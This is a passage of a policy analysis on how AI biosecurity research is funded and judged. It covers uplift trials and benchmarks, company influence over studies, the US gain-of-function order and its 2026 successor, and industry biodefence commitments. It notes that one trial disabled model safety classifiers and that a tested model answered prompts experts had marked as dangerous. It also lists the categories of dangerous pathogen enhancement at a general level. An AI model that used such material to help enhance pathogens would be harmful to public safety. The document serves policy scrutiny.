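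Benchmarks have a large advantage over laboratory trials because anyone with access can run an existing benchmark on a new model for very little money. If developers use a $400,000 benchmark on 20 models, it costs $20,000 per model, whereas a laboratory trial needs new participants each time.

The disadvantage of benchmarks is that they become less informative over time, as Anthropic found with the virology test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but some difficult ones still distinguish between models. A funder may therefore get more from adding hard questions to an existing test than from paying for a new one.

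Trials also become expensive if they are to give a clear answer. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. A repeat large enough to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing would need roughly 440 people in each group, as an earlier section explained. At the same rate it would cost

880 × $12,400 ≈ $10.9 million,

which is more than the AI Safety Fund started with. If half of the original cost was fixed, the total would still be about $6.4 million.

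Choosing an easier task saves far more money. If half of the internet-only group could finish the task, about 145 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds by the same statistical standard, and the trial would cost about $3.6 million at the original rate. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence of whether a novice could manage the hard ones. A funder should decide which of these problems it would rather have before the researchers design the study.

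### Whether the priorities came before the money

Hong and colleagues' sentence about companies and governments singling out biological risk could easily pass for an explanation of why their trial got funded. The dates do not fit that explanation well:

| Date | Funding | Statement of priority |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including on biological risk |
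| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund starts | |
| April 2024 | First grants | |
| November 2024 | Open call for proposals | |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI updates its framework |
| 26 June 2025 | Active Site trial begins | |
| 23 July 2025 | | White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 22 August 2025 | Trial ends | |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its post on biorisk and Google DeepMind its framework |
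| December 2025 | Forum announces 11 grants | |
| February 2026 | Trial results appear | Bengio and colleagues publish the second full safety report |

Hong and colleagues cite five statements, but only OpenAI's framework is older than the trial. Even the framework probably came too late to explain why the trial was run. If the team spent over a year on the trial before publishing, they had started work on it by February 2025.

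A stated priority and a grant can be connected in several ways. The statement may have caused the grant, and the funder would otherwise have spent the money differently. The same worry may have led to both. Or the researchers may have cited the statement afterwards to show why their work mattered.

The strongest case that a recommendation led to funding involves the commitments of July 2023. According to Ackerman and colleagues, these included a recommendation to develop benchmark prompts to screen models for biological risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments, started the fund three months later, and had two biological benchmarks by early 2025. The companies appear to have acted on the commitments, but they might have paid for the tests anyway because they needed a way to check their own models.

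A common cause explains more of the pattern. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote three of the five statements and also paid into the fund. The statements and the 2024 call also relied on some of the same research. The call's reading list included OpenAI's early study of whether a chatbot could help create biological threats, and a RAND study of AI in planning biological attacks. If those studies worried the companies enough to fund more research, the later statements may have made little difference.

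The statements from Anthropic, Google and the White House, and the 2026 safety report, can only be later justification for the trial. This is not dishonest, because researchers normally explain why a subject matters at the time they publish, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that the statements led to their funding. But a reader who took the sentence as history would wrongly think the statements came first.

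The 11 grants of December 2025 are harder to judge because the fund asked for proposals before the statements but may have chosen which proposals to fund afterwards. Reviewers could have read OpenAI's June forecast and favoured biology as a result. To assess this, outsiders would need to know when the fund made each decision and what share of the proposals were about biology.

The studies also influenced the statements, and this influence is better documented than the effect of the 2025 statements on funding. Bengio and colleagues cite the Virology Capabilities Test and the Forum's announcement of its biology grants in their 2026 report. xAI adopted the virology test in its safety framework, along with questions it developed with SecureBio, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company can write a usable threshold only if it can test for it, so funding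 a biology test makes it easier to treat biology as a priority.

### What company money can change

A funder can affect what people learn without interfering with results, by choosing the question, the study population and the budget. The AI Safety Fund's protections mostly address more direct influence. Under its 2024 call for proposals, critical views of its funders would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy and plan for outside researchers to check their work. The fund preferred open publication unless it would be dangerous.

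The fund lost another protection in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum took it over after the Meridian Institute announced in June that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. An industry body now manages money for independent research on its members' products. The Forum may run the fund fairly, and nothing in the list of winners suggests otherwise, but outsiders have less reason to trust that it does than when a separate organisation was in charge.

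Researchers may also hope for more work from the same companies, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Nemesys Insights won a second grant in 2025, for a project unrelated to biology, and tested a model for Amazon. SecureBio won a second grant, worked with xAI, and tests OpenAI's models before release.

The candor of Amazon's contractor, Nemesys, is somewhat reassuring. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts and that it directly answered 78, including 44 that experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's biological threshold. A contractor trying to please its client would probably have written something milder, and Amazon published the finding. But one candid report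 doesn't show what happens to the reports that companies keep private.

A company could benefit from either result. Finding no uplift makes a release easier to defend, while finding a large uplift can work as advertising, as the companies' own warnings can. Readers therefore have to look at who could change the study and when, because asking whether the result suited the funder isn't enough to detect bias.

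Hong and colleagues disclose that 15 people at six AI companies helped with the design and operations of the Active Site trial. The trial needed some cooperation from the companies because participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative among the ten named members of the advisory board, which advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

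A funder's most important power over a study is deciding when its results are released. In June 2025 the Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and make that decision. Two funders had seats on the board, so it was not fully independent of them, although they were a small minority and the board did allow publication. It would still have been better for the funders' representatives to advise on the design and leave the publication decision to the other members.

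The trial's other protections were strong. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and they registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that others could check for tampering. The researchers also published their analysis code.

Because the trial's plan was registered, readers can judge two later changes to it, both of which look reasonable. After the trial ended, but before they knew the results by group, the researchers lowered the passing mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. They also replaced a statistical test that does not work well when few people succeed.

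These protections cannot make up for a small field. A SecureBio researcher who was first author on the virology test's paper and two other people decided which participants had attended enough to count in a secondary analysis of the trial. The three did not know which group anyone was in, so they could hardly have favoured one. But when the same few people write the tests, advise the companies and judge the trials, they are likely to overlook some of the same problems.

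### Security review and slow results

Researchers need a security review because a study of dangerous abilities can reveal how to gain them. Ackerman and colleagues published only the outline of their work on bacterial threats, withholding the details of four of its nine categories. They offer the full version to people with an established record in AI safety. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the work hardest to check for scientists outside AI safety, who might be the most likely to disagree with it.

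Review can also make the published evidence look too reassuring, because a study that finds a large uplift is more dangerous to publish than one that finds none. Suppose funders pay for ten trials, and three find a large uplift. If reviewers acting in good faith hold back two of those three, only one of the eight published trials (12.5%) will show a large uplift, when the true share is 30%.

Funders can limit the problem by announcing each study before it starts, as the Forum and Sentinel Bio did. People would have noticed if their trial had disappeared. Funders could also promise to publish, at least, whether a study finished and whether officials received the full results.

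Delay is a separate problem. The AI Safety Fund announced its winners almost 11 months after its deadline, although the change of management probably accounts for some of that. Hong and colleagues published 180 days after the trial ended, which is not slow for science, but METR's author writes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. A company that needs an answer before launch will prefer a benchmark, even if a trial would be more informative.

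The METR post suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from any company's release schedule. Developers would still use quick tests on each model, and the trials would show how far those tests could be trusted. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the price of the first, so the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million would have lasted just over two and a half years. The post suggests that companies could pool contributions or government institutes could run the trials. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards after a worrying result, so it would not work for models with published weights.

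### Novices or experts, chatbots or design tools

The largest publicly reported laboratory trial tested novices using chatbots. Ackerman and colleagues defend focusing on people with little skill. They think such people are more likely to attempt an attack than highly capable groups, have more to gain from AI, and can still do substantial harm. Novices are also easier to study because researchers can recruit them from universities and randomly divide them into groups with similar experience, whereas two "experts" may have very different skills.

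The case for studying experts is that they probably benefit first. A model may save an expert months of work well before it can guide a beginner through a project, so a funder that waits for novices to succeed may learn of the risk late. The METR post also calls for work on expert studies to begin soon, because researchers will need time to learn how to do them.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Imagine a country with 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 have advanced laboratory training. If one person in a million in each group attempts an attack, there will be 100 attempts by people without the training and 0.1 by people with it. Suppose AI raises the trained group's chance of success by five percentage points. That adds

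0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 attacks.

AI would add as many attacks by novices as by experts if it raised novices' chance of success by only one in 20,000. If every attack does the same harm, novices are the bigger problem when the increase is larger than that, and experts are when it is smaller. No affordable trial could measure such a small change, so more novice trials alone cannot show which group is the bigger problem.

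The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than others to attempt an attack, and that their attacks would be no worse. History gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientifically trained members, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If either assumption is wrong, studies of experts are more valuable than the calculation suggests.

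Existing studies of experts mostly compare them with AI models rather than measure how much the models help them. The ABC-Bench team, for example, had biologists work without AI. It paid them $200 for each task they finished, so the 34 attempts it analysed cost only about $6,800. The team suspected that the biologists would have done better with familiar software and earlier feedback.

Researchers could make an expert trial cheaper by having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it. If a person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, then 40 experts who each do both give about as precise an answer as 200 experts who each do one. At 80 hours per task and $100 an hour, wages would be

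40 × 160 × $100 = $640,000

instead of $1.6 million. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard, and making sure that what people learn from the first does not help them with the second.

Design tools have received even less attention. The fund's first round did not allow studies of them alone. Its 2024 call included them in connection with language models, but no grant title clearly matches that topic. Ackerman and colleagues left them out of the bacterial benchmark. RAND notes that AI agents could let people with little expertise use these tools, but that assessments of how well agents can do this are limited. One likely reason for the neglect is that companies that sell chatbots helped pay for much of this research and wanted to know about chatbots.

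Another novice trial would cost roughly $1.9 million. For about the same amount, a funder could pay the experts' wages in the study above and fund three tests of agents using design tools, each the size of the virology benchmark. That looks like the better use of the money for now. Anthropic has already concluded that one of its models could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, and has safeguards in place, so another alarming result about novices would change little. The best argument for repeating the novice trial is that a reassuring result could justify looser filters, which would help many scientists.

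### Questions to ask about a study

A funder can use these questions before paying for a study, and a reader can use most of them afterwards:

- What decision could the result change? A study that would leave every safeguard and rule as it is may be good science, but it should not come out of a safety budget.
- Whom do the participants represent? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a model answer: a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory work is a major barrier. "Bad actors" is not specific enough.
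- What do the people without AI have instead? The internet, older AI models and help from a colleague would each give a different estimate of uplift.
- How large an effect could the study miss? A small trial that finds no significant difference may be compatible with a doubling of people's success.
- What did the researchers fix before they saw the results, and did they explain any later changes?
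- Who paid, who supplied the models, and who could delay or stop publication? The answer to the last question should not include anyone who sells the models.
- Who will learn the result if it is too dangerous to publish? The researchers should agree this with a government body before the study starts.
- Will the result still be useful when it arrives? A trial of last year's models can still show how far to trust a benchmark, but it cannot establish that this year's models are safe.
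- What did the funder turn down? If a funder publishes the topics of rejected proposals, others can see whether a gap exists because nobody applied or because nobody would pay.

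## Moving public and private money toward defence and away from risky research

Funders can also reduce biological risk by refusing to pay for experiments that might start an outbreak, or by paying for defences that would limit one, such as vaccines and warning systems. The US government began withholding money in May 2025, and grants stopped within weeks. Spending on defences moved more slowly, and in October 2026 the largest sum had still only been pledged.

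### What the May 2025 order stopped

Executive Order 14292, which also called for new DNA screening rules, is mainly about gain-of-function research. This research can make pathogens more harmful or help them spread. Some virologists do it to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic, while critics fear an altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, other countries of concern, and countries with inadequate oversight. It also required them to stop funding other life-science research in those places that could threaten public health or security. Inside the United States, agencies had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, which the order scheduled for 2 September 2025.

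President Trump signed the order the day before a policy from 2024 on the same kind of research was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

Under the order, research is dangerous if it could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

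- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Much routine microbiology fits this list. For example, a scientist who grows antibiotic-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises produces the third outcome. Only the condition about societal consequences separates that work from research that could start a pandemic, and the order did not define that condition.

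### How NIH chose what to suspend

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of life-science research, refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research from 7 May. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that it would end support for such work in the foreign countries the order covered and suspend all other support for it, with no exceptions. Grant holders had until 30 June to check their own projects for any such research NIH had missed.

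In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about resistance to treatment, but most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system. The group also cited a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. He had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

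The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to complain that the agency had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

People who wanted strict limits were unhappy with the list too. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reported that the list included almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been on it. He accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them.

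Ebright's explanation is hard to check, but both complaints could be true. NIH had a broad list of outcomes and no agreed test of how serious the consequences had to be, so which projects were stopped depended heavily on who sorted them. Some low-risk work stopped, while some of the research that had prompted the order may have continued.

The replacement policy was due in September 2025, but the White House did not release it until 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before NIH let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

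### The July 2026 policy and work done on computers

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turns the temporary suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work, with a review for less certain cases:

| Type of federally funded research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No funding |
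| Research that might become dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding only after an independent board finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | No funding |
| Other risky research abroad | Funding only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |
| Purely computational research | Not prohibited, unless it involves an entity of concern |

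The new definition keeps the seven outcomes but also covers work with a "substantial risk" of causing one of them by accident. It explicitly includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. It describes which consequences matter, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work might qualify. If it might, a committee at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and a single government-wide board makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The board can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not qualify. Agencies can request a 30-day review for emergencies or work critical to national security. This partly settles the argument Nickels described, since urgent projects can get a faster review but still need one.

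As the section on DNA screening explained, the policy covers computer-designed agents only once researchers plan to make them. Suppose a university group uses a federal grant to train a model on virus data, then uses the model to design a new virus. The policy prohibits neither step. If the group then plans to make a virus that might meet the definition, its proposal needs the same review as any other. But the government could not fund even the computer work if a foreign institution of concern carried it out abroad.

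This is a reasonable place to draw the line if the same group designs and makes the virus, but a weaker one if the group publishes the design and somebody else makes it. The policy includes an "information hazard" (knowledge that could itself lead to harm) among the possible consequences of dangerous research, but does not prohibit the computational work that could produce such knowledge.

Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The 2026 policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop a project. Its requirements don't cover companies that take no federal money for life sciences, though it encourages them to adopt similar oversight. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but under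 the 2026 policy a working group will only explore the options.

The policy did not immediately restart the suspended work. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would remain paused until it issued its own guidance, due in mid-November. Even if the guidance was on time, a project suspended in July 2025 would have lost about 16 months.

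### The government's reasons and the scientists' objections

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave the main argument for the order when President Trump signed it. He said that dangerous gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one through an accidental leak. If he is right, the public bears a risk for little benefit, and a government can fairly refuse to fund the research.

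HHS, the US health department, also defended the new approach of judging research by its possible consequences instead of by a limited list of pathogens. This is an advantage as AI design improves, because a newly designed virus would not be on any list. But a broad definition requires more judgement, and the tuberculosis suspensions had already shown how that judgement could go wrong.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, also saw this problem. He told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

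Others objected to the ban itself. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training. A hospital's infection prevention director argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that preventing outbreaks requires studying the pathogens that pose the greatest risk.

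Segal's argument is convincing for most infectious disease research but less convincing for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, because better training reduces accidents but cannot eliminate them. The independent board is the policy's best protection against overreach, if it can work quickly. The board would begin with more than 200 cases if the about 40 suspended awards and the 172 others all needed review.

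### What followed the White House's budget memo

The White House names its research priorities each year in a memo to federal agencies. On 23 September 2025, it issued *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), which covers the year beginning in October 2026 and includes both biosecurity and AI. Budget analysts at Federal Budget IQ say its health and biosecurity section treats detecting and responding to biological threats as fundamental. *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027* (McKenzie, 2025) places AI near the top of the list.

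Although the memo names both subjects, an agency could follow it by funding outbreak detection and faster AI chips without studying AI-enabled biological risk.

The memo would also "not directly influence federal spending", McKenzie and Zhang (2025) wrote in *FYI science policy briefs*. It guides what agencies request, but Congress decides what they get. Ten months later, on 22 July 2026, a House committee was still examining the budget request (House Science Committee, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026), so the biosecurity priority for fiscal 2027 had led to at most a request for money. The White House had already issued its priorities for fiscal 2028 on 21 July.

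Between March and June 2025, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, though judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. Those grants covered many kinds of research, so the total does not show how much funding biodefence lost. But because of the cuts, the memo's new priority is weak evidence that overall spending on protection against disease was about to rise.

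### OpenAI's summit, investments and plan

OpenAI approached defence as a host, an investor and a supplier. A summit like the one it announced for July 2025 can lead to useful partnerships but doesn't commit anyone to spending money. OpenAI's biodefence plan from a year later does not mention the summit or its results.

In the autumn of 2025, two young companies backed by OpenAI announced new funding. Valthos, which builds software to detect biological threats and speed up countermeasures, raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which develops defences against threats that AI might make possible, raised $15 million in a round led by OpenAI. Other investors also contributed, so OpenAI's share was less than the combined $45 million. The Red Queen Bio deal involved a declared conflict of interest, and although the declaration alerts outsiders to the conflict, it does not remove the incentive behind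 it.

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan with five actions: give trusted defenders access to its models, speed up vaccines and treatments, build early-warning systems, improve diagnosis and emergency response, and measure the results. The plan covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, so its scope is wider than the terrorism scenario behind the company's "High" threshold. It also includes protections that work without identifying the pathogen, such as better respirators and cleaner indoor air.

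OpenAI justifies the plan by arguing that useful biological abilities will spread whatever it does, so responsible institutions should build defences before "less responsible actors" can use similar tools. This is persuasive if defenders can turn a head start into finished products, but OpenAI also acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. Unlike attackers, vaccine developers have to run trials and get regulators' approval, and their vaccine must then reach millions of people. A few months of early access may therefore help defenders less than it first appears.

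The plan contains no budget. OpenAI offers models, expertise and evaluations, and suggests that governments fund testing facilities and support manufacturing, which are likely to be among the plan's most expensive parts. The company wants people to judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warnings and better countermeasures, but it sets no numerical targets or dates for them.

A footnote in the plan bars approved users from using OpenAI's models to design, plan or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, as the 2025 US order or any later federal framework defines it. OpenAI's rule therefore covers some computer work that the government's policy does not prohibit. The definition is also ambiguous. If OpenAI interpreted it as NIH did in July 2025, the company could refuse to help a tuberculosis researcher study drug resistance.

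### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced a much larger sum on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with funding of "up to £300mn". The lab will start by working to detect biological threats early and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

Only £100 million of the total is government funding. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will also contribute, but the announcement gives no value for their contributions.

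Credits are useful to a lab that plans to run AI models on a large scale, but they cannot pay for biologists, freezers or clinical trials. They may also cost the companies less than their stated value. If £200 million of credits and services cost the companies 40% of that to provide, their real contribution would be £80 million, less than the government's. The lab may find it hard to switch suppliers after building its systems around one company's models.

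The public money is still substantial. It is almost 12 times the £8.5 million in the UK AI Security Institute's earlier grants programme. By the time of the October announcement, the main defence commitments had reached these stages:

| Source of the commitment | Amount | Form | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in Valthos | $30 million | Investment | Raised |
| Investors in Red Queen Bio | $15 million | Investment | Raised |
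| OpenAI's biodefence plan | No sum given | Access to models and partnerships | Announced, with some access already available |
| UK government, for the lab | £100 million | Public funding | Announced |
| OpenAI, for the lab | £100 million | Computing power, credits and access | Announced |
| Anthropic, for the lab | Up to £100 million | Credits, access and support | Announced |

Money a company has raised is closer to being spent than money a government has announced, but neither has necessarily paid for any research yet. The lab could make this easier to track by publishing what it spends each year, listing cash and credits separately.

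### Whether defence can replace limits on models

A model safeguard such as a chatbot filter can protect people everywhere from the day the chatbot is released, but only against misuse of that chatbot. Biodefences such as vaccines and warning systems can help against outbreaks from any source, including nature and the misuse of models with published weights, but they may take years to develop, and the people who need them most may not get them first.

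A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose outbreaks kill an average of 100,000 people a year, and AI contributes to 2,000 of those deaths. Defences that prevented 10% of all the deaths would save

100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 lives a year,

while safeguards that halved AI's contribution would save 1,000. If the defences took five years to build, the safeguards would have saved 5,000 lives before the defences saved any, but the defences would overtake them during the sixth year. For the safeguards to save as many lives each year as the finished defences, AI would have to contribute to 20,000 of the deaths.

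These numbers are invented, and an average does not show the risk of a rare catastrophe, which worries people most. An attacker might also design a pathogen to escape existing vaccines, which would make defences less effective against deliberate attacks than against natural outbreaks. Respirators and clean air would be less affected because they do not depend on recognising the pathogen. Still, the calculation suggests that defence is worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger, and that unfinished defences cannot justify removing safeguards.

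A company might want to present its defence spending as a reason to loosen its limits. OpenAI does not do this in its plan, and it promises to develop safeguards alongside new abilities. But every model OpenAI supplies to defenders also gives it evidence of public benefit to cite when it argues for a release.

The case for letting AI companies profit from defence is that they have the models, the experts and the money. An effective countermeasure is valuable even if its investors get rich, and it seems fair for companies whose products may add to a risk to help pay for reducing it. Investors who expect a return also have a reason to insist on a product that works.

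Unlike a contribution, an investment may make the company a profit. A developer that owns part of a biodefence business benefits when governments worry more about AI-enabled attacks, and its own warnings can increase that worry. The developer could also come to rely on the business for advice about whether its own models are dangerous.

The British lab avoids part of this problem because it is a non-profit, though its two largest corporate supporters still gain a prominent user of their products. The government also relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for voluntary access to unreleased models, which gives officials another reason to stay on good terms with them. It would be safer if companies gave some of their support in cash, with no say over how the lab spends it, and if the lab remained free to buy from their competitors. Developers should also keep anyone with a financial stake in a countermeasure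 out of decisions about whether a model is safe to release.
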